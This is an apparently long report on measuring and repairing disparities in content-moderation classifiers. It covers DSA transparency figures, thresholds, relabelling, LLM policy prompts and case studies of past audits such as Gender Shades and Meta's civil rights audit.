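These methods can produce very different results for the same system. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them by mistake. Users appeal 4,000 removals, and the platform reverses 1,200.

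| Method | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel a random sample of removals | 5,000 ÷ 100,000 | 5% |
| Successful appeals as a share of removals | 1,200 ÷ 100,000 | 1.2% |
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 1,200 ÷ 4,000 | 30% |

None of these is the false positive rate, which would also require the number of acceptable posts that stayed up.

Real appeal figures vary just as much. Platforms in the EU reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed over two years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*. The independent bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms overturned 52 percent of the decisions in the cases they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Users who take a dispute that far probably have unusually strong cases, so neither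 figure is a good estimate of how often platforms are wrong.

Appeals are especially misleading for comparing groups. If a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts in each of two languages, and 40 percent of the affected users appeal in one language but only 10 percent in the other, the second language will appear to have a quarter as many errors as the first. People may appeal less because the form is not in their language or because they expect to lose. An audit that relied on appeals would then undercount errors most among the users the platform serves worst.

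Definitions can also change between reports. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), which announces its report for the first half of 2025, gives an "accuracy rate" of 99.2 percent without defining it. For the second half, according to Social Media Today, TikTok stated that 97.6 percent of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". That figure matches the precision in TikTok's template report, which gives an accuracy of 91.8 percent. A reader who compared 99.2 percent with 91.8 percent would think that TikTok's moderation had become much worse, when the company may only have changed its definition of accuracy.

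### Do the figures match the companies' own records?

Even a well-defined figure can be wrong. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) studied the first round of independent DSA audits, which covered 19 very large platforms and search engines and mostly date from 2024. Seven of the 19 did not get a clean result on the basic reporting duties in Article 15. X left out the error rates of its automated systems and the safeguards it applied to them. LinkedIn's auditors could not verify its figures because the company had no documented list of the systems and processes that produced them. Auditors of Zalando, an online fashion retailer, applied the company's own methods to its internal data and got different numbers from those it had published.

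These findings predate the template. KPMG (2026) reports that audit results have since improved, but still lists transparency reporting as a difficulty. A common format does not make the contents correct. For the second half of 2025, YouTube reported about 30 million own-initiative actions against user content for breaking its terms, but the public database contained only 170,000. X reported 21 million, and the database contained none. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no database entries as fully automated.

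Outsiders can find such contradictions without access to the company. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) treats inconsistencies between Instagram's various disclosures as possible signs of misreporting or poor governance. Zornetta found that few paid auditors systematically compared the reports with the database, and X's auditor passed X's database submissions even though X had reported 19,828 automated actions and marked no database entry as automated. Both sources come from the company, so they can agree and still be wrong, and a mismatch does not show which one is wrong. But an audit report should at least state which other records the auditor checked and what did not match.

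Audit reports should also include their revision history. The Commission's regulation lets companies correct a published report if they mark the new version, highlight and explain the changes, and keep every version public for at least five years. Snap, for example, reissued its February 2026 report in April as *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) and kept the original available. An outside archive is still useful. Verfassungsblog's *Hack the DSA* (2025), an account of a workshop of 30 experts, warns that companies could quietly amend their reports on the risks of their services, and describes how one team built a public library of these reports. It also calls for more source data and details of methods, but warns that a rigid template can encourage "cosmetic compliance". The first template reports support both points, since most platforms filled in the fields but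 the numbers still can't be compared.

### What can an auditor reasonably withhold?

Test posts that are still in use have the strongest case for secrecy, since a company could train on them. Before releasing them, the auditor can publish a hash of the test file, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing even one label would change the code, so readers can later confirm that the auditor did not alter the test after seeing the results. Trujillo and colleagues propose hashes for the transparency reports themselves.

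The case for hiding exact thresholds is weaker. Knowing that a platform removes posts scoring 0.9 or more does not by itself help a spammer much, because people who post usually can't see their scores. A persistent spammer can also find the limit without being told, by posting variations until one stays up. Readers can judge the error rates without knowing the threshold, provided the auditor measured them at the threshold in use. But to interpret a change in the error rates, they need to know whether the threshold has changed and in which direction. A reasonable compromise is to publish the direction of any change and give the exact value to the regulator. The auditor can also publish a hash of the threshold, but must first combine the threshold with a long, secret random string. Otherwise anyone could hash every likely value until one matched.

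An audit report should normally publish the policy text, including any instructions given to a large language model, because small changes in wording can alter the model's decisions. A company may have good reason to withhold a list of coded terms its systems look for, since people could use it to avoid detection. The report should then mark the omission and identify the version, so readers can tell when the hidden part changes.

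Error rates can be sensitive as well. Abusers who read that a classifier misses 40 percent of abuse in one language learn where they are least likely to be caught. A short delay before publication would give the company time to respond, but the people who receive the abuse already know about it, and long secrecy mainly protects the company from pressure to fix the problem. Publishing false positive rates carries much less of this risk. Very small counts might also identify the volunteers who supplied the posts. The auditor can merge groups with such counts or report only that they were too small to judge.

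The DSA similarly lets companies remove confidential or dangerous details from the public versions of their risk assessments and audit reports, but they must send regulators the complete versions with their reasons for the removals. According to the European Commission, redactions should be exceptional, and the company must justify each one. This permission does not cover the transparency reports, which contain the accuracy figures. An independent auditor could adopt the same rule and list each withheld item, the reason for withholding it, who holds it and when it will become public.

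## How is a disparity fixed, and how is the fix shown to have worked?

An audit may find that a classifier flags twice as many acceptable posts in one language as in another, but may not show why. The cause could be the training data, the labels, the policy text, the software that prepares each post, or the threshold, and fixing one of these may not fix the others.

### Finding the cause

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | First repair to try |
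|---|---|---|
| Training data | Changing only the group term changes the score | Add or reweight examples |
| Labels | Specialists overturn more of one group's training labels than another's | Relabel |
| Policy wording (for an LLM) | Rewording the policy changes the gap | Rewrite the policy |
| Preprocessing | The classifier receives less of one group's text | Change the input limit |
| Threshold | Another threshold would bring both of the group's error rates into line | Set a separate threshold |
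| Test content | The gap shrinks when every group gets the same sentences | Repair the kind of post that causes the errors |

An outside auditor can swap group terms and, if the service returns scores, try other thresholds. Usually only the company can inspect training labels or see how much text reaches the classifier. The cause also affects how much work a fix takes. Subasi and Chudziak point out that an afternoon could be enough for an engineer to change an input limit like the one that cut more text from Vietnamese TikTok clips, but that changing how a model represents a language means retraining it.

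An LLM's stated reasons can help diagnose a disparity. Wang and Song compared the reasons models gave for sentences that differed only in the group named. In 22 of the 30 sentence templates where Hy4 Preview missed hate against women, its explanation described the statement as personal or as not targeting a group, yet cited protected status when the same sentence named another group. Such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its decision, so they suggest a cause without proving it.

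The same study shows why a gap does not always need a group-specific fix. Reclaimed slurs accounted for 8 of GLM-5.3-Flash's 13 false positives about Black people. MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of 173 items that quoted hate speech to challenge it. These errors were spread evenly across groups, so better handling of quotations would help every group.

### Adding or reweighting examples

When a model has learned to associate a group's name with hate, developers can expand its training data with harmless posts that mention the group, or with copies of existing posts that have the group term changed. They can also give rare kinds of post more weight in training, which has much the same effect as duplicating them.

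Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, tested reweighting on DistilBERT, a small language model, with 200,000 comments from Civil Comments. Surana weighted each comment in inverse proportion to the size of its group, with weights capped at 50. The BPSN AUC (low when harmless comments about a group score too high) rose from 0.80 to 0.92 for gay people. But the BNSP AUC (low when toxic comments about a group score too low) fell from 0.95 to 0.83 for white people.

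At a threshold of 0.5, the original model's total error rate was 16.5 percentage points higher for comments about gay people than for comments that mentioned no group. Reweighting reduced this gap to 12.6 points but increased the gap for comments about Black people from 16.7 to 22.8 points. The reweighted model also scored 4.3 percent of harmless comments about gay people above 0.99, while the original scored none that high. That is at most five comments, but a platform that automatically removes posts with very high scores would remove them.

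New examples can also be too narrow. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of speech recognition, describes a case where synthetic accented speech improved recognition only for the accents it imitated and increased errors for some others. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) tripled its training data on reclaimed slurs by translating tweets into another language and back. Its improvements came from several changes combined, so the effect of the extra tweets alone is unclear. Translation may also remove the dialect features that the model most needs to learn.

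### Relabelling and debiasing

More examples will not help if their labels are wrong. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for correcting labels, applied to 8,260 training tweets in African American English (AAE) that annotators had labelled toxic. The researchers had GPT-3, an early LLM, rewrite each tweet in white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless, which changed 954 labels. They checked 50 of these changes themselves and on average agreed with 84 percent.

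They compared relabelling with two ways of debiasing a model without correcting the labels. The first trained the model alongside another that saw only dialect, so that the main model would learn to rely on other features. The second trained the model on only the hardest-to-learn third of the training tweets. The last column uses a separate set of tweets by people who had stated their race.

| Method | False positive rate for AAE tweets | Flagging rate for Black authors minus rate for white authors |
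|---|---|---|
| Original training | 16.8% | 5.4 points |
| Training around dialect | 16.1% | 5.1 points |
| Hardest third of tweets | 13.7% | 5.3 points |
| Relabelling | 12.7% | 3.7 points |

Relabelling did best on both measures, but about two thirds of the gap between Black and white authors remained. Nobody had labelled the second set of tweets, so the researchers had to assume that both groups were equally likely to write toxic posts. They also warned against using GPT-3's translations in a real system and recommended recruiting people who speak African American English (AAE). *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (Iftimie and Zinn, 2020) also found that the success of debiasing depended heavily on how developers had built the training data.

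The dialect problem persists in newer models. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) cites an audit in which several LLMs rated the same sentences as more toxic when they were written in AAE rather than Standard American English.

Telling annotators a post's dialect or its author's community can improve their labels, but giving a classifier such context does not always help. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) used tweets and profile texts to estimate whether authors were LGBTQ+, then gave that estimate to a slur classifier. The classifier was statistically no better than a strong model without the estimate, so the method added a serious privacy risk for no clear benefit.

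### Changing the training objective

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a model can do well on average while making many errors on a small group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) gives more weight to groups with higher losses. After each batch, it multiplies a group's weight by exp(η × L), where L is the group's current loss and η controls how fast the weights change.

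In Surana's test, Group DRO reduced the error gap for Black people from 16.7 to 14.7 points and for gay people from 16.5 to 13.7, but the gap for white people rose slightly. It also made the model's scores less reliable for everyone, as the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 1.3 to 13.4 percentage points. Comments that mentioned no group still had 83 percent of the weight, so this was a weak test of the method.

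### Moving the threshold

*How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity model wrongly flagged AAE posts more often whichever single threshold the operator chose. Setting a separate threshold for each group works well when one group's scores are simply too high. In the earlier example, where every post in group B scored 0.2 above its counterpart in group A, raising group B's threshold from 0.45 to 0.65 would make both error rates equal across the two groups.

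Separate thresholds also have some support in theory. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) cites proofs that they are the best way to equalise false positive rates if the scores are the best possible probability estimates, but real scores often are not. When Surana chose a separate threshold for each group, the error gap barely changed for white people (19.9 to 19.7 points) and rose for Muslims (9.3 to 11.2 points). Some harmless comments scored as high as toxic ones, so no threshold could separate them.

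This hypothetical example shows the drawback of using a threshold to repair poor ranking. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier wrongly flags 2 percent of acceptable posts about group A and misses 20 percent of hateful posts about that group. It scores posts about group B as follows.

| Score | Acceptable posts about group B | Hateful posts about group B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 9,500 | 100 |
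| 0.7 to 0.8 | 300 | 75 |
| 0.8 or more | 200 | 325 |

With the same threshold as group A, group B has a false positive rate of 5 percent and a false negative rate of 20 percent. Raising group B's threshold to 0.8 lowers its false positive rate to 2 percent, the same as group A's, so 300 fewer acceptable posts are removed. But it also raises the false negative rate to 35 percent, so 175 hateful posts stay up instead of 100. The audit's main measure shows complete success even though group B is exposed to 75 percent more undetected hate speech.

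Separate thresholds for each language are easier to apply than separate thresholds by race or religion, because a platform can usually detect a post's language without inferring anything else about its author. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system, set toxicity thresholds for each pair of languages so that about 5 percent of professionally written harmless sentences would exceed them. Testing on harmless sentences does not measure how much abuse a threshold misses. Language pairs without test sentences used a general threshold, so the languages with the least data did not get thresholds of their own.

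Even so, checking thresholds in each language is better than assuming one threshold works for all of them. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) warns that thresholds validated only in English produce much less reliable decisions in lower-resource languages, and that users see no sign that anything is wrong. Hartmann and colleagues urged commercial moderation services to give customers better guidance on setting thresholds.

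### Rewriting the policy for an LLM

Editing a policy is much quicker than retraining a model, but the model may not apply the new text as intended. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which explicitly protects people based on sex, Hy4 Preview's excess rate of missed hate against women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points, not a significant change. Adding immigrants to the definition might stop the model from missing hate against them, but the result for women suggests naming a group is not always enough.

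*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight LLM-based systems, mostly from 2024, on the 300 posts with slurs that Chance and colleagues had used to test Perspective. For ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. The model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang call this a uniform shift that did not improve the model's ability to distinguish the two uses. The larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests that this ability improved slightly, but the model also became more likely to miss real abuse.

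Adding definitions also helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. Two moderation models, LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard, could not use the extra instructions in this test, and WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use. Improving on these two would therefore require retraining or replacing them.

A new policy can also change results just because it is worded differently. *Safety-Flag* (2026) swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" without changing the rule. On one test, Gemma 2's false alarm rate fell from 26 to 4 percent, and its miss rate rose from 6 to 46 percent. An auditor should therefore compare a new exemption with several rewordings of the old policy that leave the rule unchanged before crediting the exemption with an improvement. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that written prompts alone are too unstable to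 guarantee how a system will moderate.

### Sending uncertain posts to people

Human review can catch mistakes if the classifier is uncertain when it is wrong. In Surana's test, setting aside the 30 percent of comments with the least confident predictions cut the original model's error rate from 5.35 percent to 0.75 percent on the rest. But among those remaining comments, the error rate was 11 percentage points higher for comments about white people than for comments that mentioned no group. The model's wrong predictions about white people were often high-confidence, so a human reviewer would not have seen them. With Group DRO, the error rate on the remaining comments rose as the model set more aside.

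Human review can also create a new disparity between languages. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, tested three commercial AI services on requests to a voice assistant in 51 languages. When OpenAI's service handled only requests on which it was at least 90 percent confident and the rest went to a person, it handled 59 percent of English requests and 36 percent of Swahili ones. Requests that it had interpreted correctly but still sent to a person made up 32 percent of all Swahili requests and 22 percent of all English ones. Setting a separate threshold for each language, all with a target error rate of 5 percent, did not close the gap. Translating requests into English nearly closed it at the 90 percent threshold. However, the study did not test moderation, where translation might lose a slur's meaning.

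If moderation follows the same pattern, a platform needs more reviewers per post in Swahili than in English, or Swahili speakers will wait longer for a decision. The choice of reviewers matters too. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) analysed 236,645 ratings and found that social groups differed in how much moderation they wanted, even for comments they considered equally toxic. This implies that an unrepresentative pool of reviewers would protect some groups less than others.

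### Equality by making one group worse off

A company could also close the false positive gap in the threshold example by lowering group A's threshold until it wrongly removed 5 percent of acceptable posts about that group too. This would wrongly remove 300 more of every 10,000 acceptable posts about group A, without reducing wrongful removals of posts about group B. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this as the levelling-down objection, which holds that reducing inequality is not an improvement if the only change is that the better-off lose something.

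Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods level down because they measure only gaps between groups. They propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead. For example, a platform could require a false positive rate of at most 2 percent and a false negative rate of at most 20 percent. In the threshold example, group A meets this standard, but no threshold meets it for group B, so the platform would need a better classifier. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) compares this approach with minimax fairness, which minimises the loss of the worst-off group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a minimum for each group, so that a repair cannot simply make the better-off group worse off.

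Levelling down can be justified in some cases. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of Benton County in Oregon, which temporarily stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone during a dispute over same-sex marriage, to press for equal rights. A platform might likewise suspend automatic removals in every language until it had fixed the classifier for one of them. That would prevent wrongful automatic removals but leave more abuse online, so the suspension would need a time limit.

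A company can meet a fairness target without clearly helping people, as a case from advertising shows. In a 2022 settlement with the American government, Meta agreed to make the audiences for housing adverts more representative by race and gender. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found that Meta's system reduced the measured disparity but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The target was based on how often adverts appeared rather than how many individuals saw them. An alternative that split the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group than Meta's system did.

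Treating groups differently to make their outcomes more equal is also disputed. Some people think fairness means applying the same rule to everyone, so a threshold that depends on an author's race is wrong even if it reduces errors. Others argue that using the same threshold for everyone isn't equal treatment if the scores are biased. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, American equality law emphasises equal treatment, and courts have repeatedly accepted levelling down. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court allowed Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of integrating them. EU law gives more weight to people's actual opportunities, which makes levelling down harder to justify. These cases are too different from content moderation to settle whether a platform may use group-specific thresholds.

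Companies can avoid much of this dispute by first trying repairs that apply the same rule to everyone, such as correcting labels or removing an input limit. If those fail, setting different thresholds by language is easier to defend than setting them by race, though language can also be closely linked to ethnicity.

### A remediation record

The record below continues the specimen audit of a harassment classifier. All its entries are invented.

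| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | In May 2026, version 4.1 hid 6.2% of acceptable Polish comments and 3.0% of German ones, a gap of 3.2 points (2.6–3.8) |
| Effect on users | 32,000 more wrongly hidden comments per million acceptable Polish comments than at the German rate |
| Probable cause | Annotators labelled friendly swearing as harassment; specialists overturned 14% of a sample of Polish harassment labels and 4% of a German one |
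| Other causes checked | Input limit: the classifier receives the same share of text in both languages. Threshold: matching the German false positive rate would raise Polish misses from 16% to 27% |
| Interim measure | From 1 June, Polish-speaking reviewers check comments before the platform hides them |
| Change | Version 4.2, trained on relabelled Polish comments, live since 14 September; same threshold and policy |
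| Responsible | Director of classifier quality; deadline 30 September |
| Retest | In November, on new comments from October: Polish 360 of 10,000 wrongly flagged (3.6%), German 300 of 10,000 (3.0%), gap 0.6 points (0.1–1.1) |
| Old version on the same new comments | Polish 610 of 10,000 wrongly flagged (6.1%) |
| Missed violations | Polish 104 of 590 (17.6%), compared with 94 of 588 (16.0%) in May; change 1.6 points (−2.6 to 5.9) |
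| Other groups | German false positives unchanged; too few Maltese comments to judge |
| Next test | March 2027, or within a week of a new model, threshold or policy |
| Status | False positives repaired; effect on missed harassment undecided |

The cause stays "probable" in the record because a successful repair does not prove the diagnosis. Retraining may have changed other things, such as the mix of Polish comments in the training data. Listing the other causes checked lets readers challenge the diagnosis and saves the next team from repeating the work.

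The status is mixed because the retest included too few violating comments to rule out a substantial rise in missed harassment. Distinguishing a miss rate of 16 percent from one of 18 percent would take about 5,500 violating comments in each test. The auditor could probably use far fewer by sending the same violating comments to both versions of the classifier, since the two versions would classify most of them the same way.

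### Designing the retest

The retest needs fresh posts because a repair can work on familiar data and fail elsewhere. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the hardest third of the training tweets, the false positive rate for AAE fell by 3.1 points on the original test set, but the gap between Black and white authors on the separate tweets fell by less than 0.1. The two tests used different measures, which may explain part of the difference. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes a tool for adding difficult examples to a test set while editing an LLM's policy. Those examples are useful for development, but the final test needs different ones because the editor has already adjusted the policy to them.

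The new posts used to test a fix should come from the same platform and sampling method as the original audit, because a very different dataset would not repeat the same test. When Surana ran the original Civil Comments model on HateXplain, its AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.564, which is too close to chance for a useful comparison between groups.

When retesting after a fix, the auditor should use the same measure, the same labelling rules and the same minimum gap that counts as a finding. Otherwise a company could fail on false positive rates and then announce success on precision.

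Some apparent improvements are due to chance. Suppose a classifier has the same underlying false positive rate, 5 percent, in 20 languages, and an auditor tests it on 1,000 acceptable posts in each. The highest measured rate will typically be about 6.3 percent, and a retest of that language will usually give a rate closer to 5 percent, even if the company has done nothing. Running the old and new versions of the classifier on the same fresh posts avoids this problem and separates the effect of the repair from changes in what people write. The company therefore has to keep the old version available until the retest is finished.

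The auditor also needs to measure both error rates for every other group, because a repair can reduce errors for one group while increasing them for another. An auditor who retested Hy4 Preview only on hate against women, for example, would not have noticed that the added definition made it miss more hate against immigrants. The auditor should set a limit in advance on how much either error rate may rise for each group. If the sample is too small to show that a group is within the limit, the record should list that group as undecided.

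A repair can also be lost later if a team retrains the model on the old labels or a new LLM applies the repaired policy differently. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* mentions AI Watchman, a 2025 study that detected unannounced policy changes by tracking which content models refused to handle. To detect such a loss, the auditor can add some of the retest posts to the fixed set and continue the scheduled tests on fresh samples.

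## Have published audits led companies to make repairs?

The best evidence that publishing an audit leads to repairs comes from outside content moderation. Three companies that sold face-analysis software released better versions within seven months of learning an audit's results, and outside researchers confirmed the improvement. Meta has reported many changes to its moderation after audits and reviews, but there is little outside evidence that they reduced errors.

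### Face-analysis companies that an audit named

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photo. The photos showed members of parliament, with similar numbers of men and women and of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. The resulting paper, known as Gender Shades, named the companies in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding products from Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates in percent.

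| Company | Named in the first audit | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9 | 1.6 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Kairos | No | – | 6.6 | – | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | – | 8.7 | – | 31.4 |

The timing and the companies' own statements suggest that the Gender Shades audit had an effect. The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and Microsoft and Megvii did so after about six months. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates.

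But this was not a controlled experiment. Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos, whose error rates may have fallen just as fast from a higher starting point. Kairos had responded publicly to the first audit, although the audit did not name it. And the named companies' error rates for lighter-skinned men were already close to zero in 2017, so any general improvement in the software would mainly have helped the other groups, even if nobody was trying to close the gap.

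After running its own version of the audit, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17.0 percent that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99 percent confident.

A later test suggests that the repairs were real but narrow. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019 on photos of 80 celebrities. Amazon had already appeared in a public audit, but Clarifai had not. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst of four groups (lighter-skinned and darker-skinned men and women).

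| Company | Guessing gender | Guessing age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.5 |
| Amazon | 0.5 | 29.1 |
| Clarifai | 19.1 | 11.2 |

Amazon's small gender gap fits the idea that naming a company prompts it to make repairs. However, celebrity photos may be easier for such software than photos of politicians, so the result is not directly comparable with Amazon's error rates in 2018. Because the age gaps were large, the researchers suggested that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks they are publicly audited for. A company that fixes its hate-speech classifier after an audit might likewise leave a disparity in its harassment classifier.

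Companies can also withdraw a product. In June 2020, during protests against racism in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police.

The result may not carry over to moderation, for several reasons. People disagree much more about whether a post is hateful than about the labels in the face test. The face-analysis companies apparently used more varied training data, which reduced overall errors as well as the gaps between groups and so made their products easier to sell. In moderation, reducing wrongful removals often means missing more abuse, and a platform may earn little from improving its service in a small language. The companies in the face test also sold similar products to customers who could compare them, whereas people cannot easily leave a social network that all their friends use. Finally, outsiders could retest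 the face products by buying access and sending the same photos again, but they cannot do this with most platforms' own moderation systems.

### Facebook's civil rights audit

In 2018, under pressure from civil rights groups and members of Congress, Facebook agreed to an audit of its effects on civil rights in the United States. The company had not committed to publishing the results when the work began, but agreed to do so after further pressure, according to *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020). Murphy and Cacace led the audit and drew on the concerns of more than 100 organisations and on information from the company. They did not test error rates across groups.

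Among other problems, the auditors examined Facebook's wrongful removal of posts that condemned hate speech. In response, the company ran two trials. In one, reviewers specialised in a few types of violation for six months. In the other, they answered a series of questions about a post before deciding whether it broke a rule, instead of deciding first and giving a reason afterwards. Facebook also clarified its guidance on reclaimed slurs and on posts that condemn hate speech. It reported that specialisation and the clearer guidance on condemnation had reduced false positives, but the auditors' report gives no figures.

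These repairs all concerned human reviewers. Of the hate speech Facebook was removing by March 2020, its software found 89 percent before any user reported it. But Facebook said the software removed posts by itself only if they closely matched earlier violations or common attacks, and that people decided the rest. Now that Meta is giving more of those decisions to AI, the clearer guidance will help only if the AI receives and correctly applies it.

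The auditors learned much less about the classifiers. Facebook had a tool for comparing a model's accuracy across groups. Before India's 2019 election, it had used the tool to check whether a model that identified political posts was accurate across languages and regions. But using the tool was voluntary, and Murphy and Cacace could not judge how well the company's efforts against bias worked, partly because they did not have full access to the details. When Facebook removed a hateful post, it did not record which group the post had attacked, so it lacked the data to check whether it missed more hate against Muslims, for example, than against other groups.

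In November 2021, Meta (2021) reported that it had implemented 65 of the audit's 117 recommendations and actions and declined two, with 42 in progress or ongoing and eight under evaluation. The table shows some of the recommendations and actions that matter most for errors across groups.

| Recommendation | Status in November 2021 |
|---|---|
| Finish the trial of specialised reviewers | Implemented |
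| Finish the trial of guided questions | Implemented |
| Help reviewers recognise posts that condemn hate speech | Implemented |
| Collect data on hate speech against particular groups | In progress or ongoing |
| Make safeguards against bias mandatory and regularly test existing models | Under evaluation |
| Publish data on which groups hate speech targets | Under evaluation |

"Implemented" here means Meta had finished a trial or changed its tools and training, neither of which shows that errors fell. Meta had not yet committed to the mandatory safeguards or to publishing data on the targeted groups, which would have done more to reveal disparities. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Meta Takes Steps on Civil Rights, More Work Is Needed* (2021) praised the company for examining its practices, but warned that "an audit alone does not fix problems".

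In March 2023, Austin (2023) reported for Meta in *An Update on Meta's Civil Rights Progress* that 97 items were implemented or ongoing, 11 were in progress, three were under evaluation and six had been declined. Meta had grouped ongoing work with unfinished work in 2021, but now grouped it with finished work. Moving about 30 items between these categories would account for almost all of the rise from 65 to 97. Austin did not name the six declined items, so readers cannot tell from the update whether Meta had rejected the mandatory safeguards.

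The audit's advertising reforms had a stronger outside check, because Facebook agreed, after settling discrimination lawsuits in 2019, to let the groups that had sued it test its advertising system. Imana and colleagues also tested Meta's housing adverts and confirmed that the disparity had shrunk, but Meta had made that change under a settlement with the American government, so the result is weak evidence that publication alone would have been enough.

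### The review of Arabic and Hebrew moderation

In September 2022, the consultancy BSR published a review of how Meta had moderated posts in Arabic and Hebrew during the violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021. Meta had commissioned the review after a recommendation from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. BSR found more over-moderation per user in Arabic and more under-moderation in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Another was that Arabic posts did not always reach reviewers who understood the dialect.

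Meta promised to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part. It said it would assess whether six others were feasible, and it declined one. It also introduced a Hebrew classifier, though it may have started that work before BSR published its review.

In October 2023, after war broke out between Israel and Hamas, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was not using the Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because the company had too little data to make it work properly. The report relied on internal information, so someone reading Meta's public statements could reasonably have thought the repair was complete. The newspaper also reported that Meta had temporarily lowered the confidence its software needed to hide comments from the Palestinian territories, from 80 percent to 25 percent. A change that large could easily cancel out the benefit of a better classifier.

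Human Rights Watch collected 1,050 cases from October and November 2023 in which Meta had removed or suppressed content. It judged that 1,049 of them involved peaceful support for Palestinians. People had sent in these cases in response to a request, so the total does not show how often Meta made mistakes or how much more often it made them about one side.

EFF says that researchers in the region still report excessive moderation of Arabic and that ways for users to get mistakes corrected have "all but collapsed". This suggests that the problem persists, but without comparable error rates from 2021 and later, it is impossible to tell whether it has shrunk.

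### The breast cancer case

In October 2020, Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's photos of breast cancer symptoms, even though the nudity rules allowed such images. The company restored the post after the Oversight Board took up the case, and in January 2021 the Board ruled that the removal had been wrong. The Board recommended that the company improve its detection of text in images, since the text in this post made its purpose clear, and continuously audit a representative sample of its automated removals.

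The breast cancer case was one of six in which the Board made a total of 18 recommendations in the first quarter of 2021. Meta reported that it was implementing 14 of them fully or in part. In response to this case, it improved its detection of text in images and added a classifier for health-related pictures. Meta estimated, in figures the Board later published, that over 30 days in early 2023 these changes helped send human reviewers about 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

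The figure of 2,500 posts is more informative than a status label, but it came from Meta and doesn't include how many similar posts the software still wrongly removed that month. If that number was 500, the repair prevented most of the mistakes, but if it was 50,000, the repair made little difference. Some of the 2,500 posts may also have broken the rules. The Board later dealt with the wrongful removal of a video about breast self-examination, so the problem had not disappeared.

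The Board's public tracker separates recommendations that Meta has published evidence of implementing from those that Meta only says it has implemented. This is a useful check on the company's promises, but even good evidence that Meta installed a new classifier does not show how many errors remain.

Meta is now moving this work to large language models, which could preserve the repair, improve on it or undo it. The Oversight Board has early, confidential access to the new system, according to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), and has called for independent oversight and more transparent data. With enough access, the Board could test whether the new system recognises posts about breast cancer and publish the error rate.

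### The moderation services audited in 2024 and 2025

None of the companies in the 2024 and 2025 audits of commercial moderation services is known to have announced a repair in response. Several of the services have changed, but possibly for unrelated reasons. OpenAI released a new moderation model in September 2024, a month after Hartmann and colleagues sent the last queries for their 2025 paper and before the paper came out. Microsoft had already decided to retire the service they tested and was offering a replacement. Jigsaw is about to shut down Perspective.

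A retest could therefore find smaller disparities even if nobody at these companies had read the audits.

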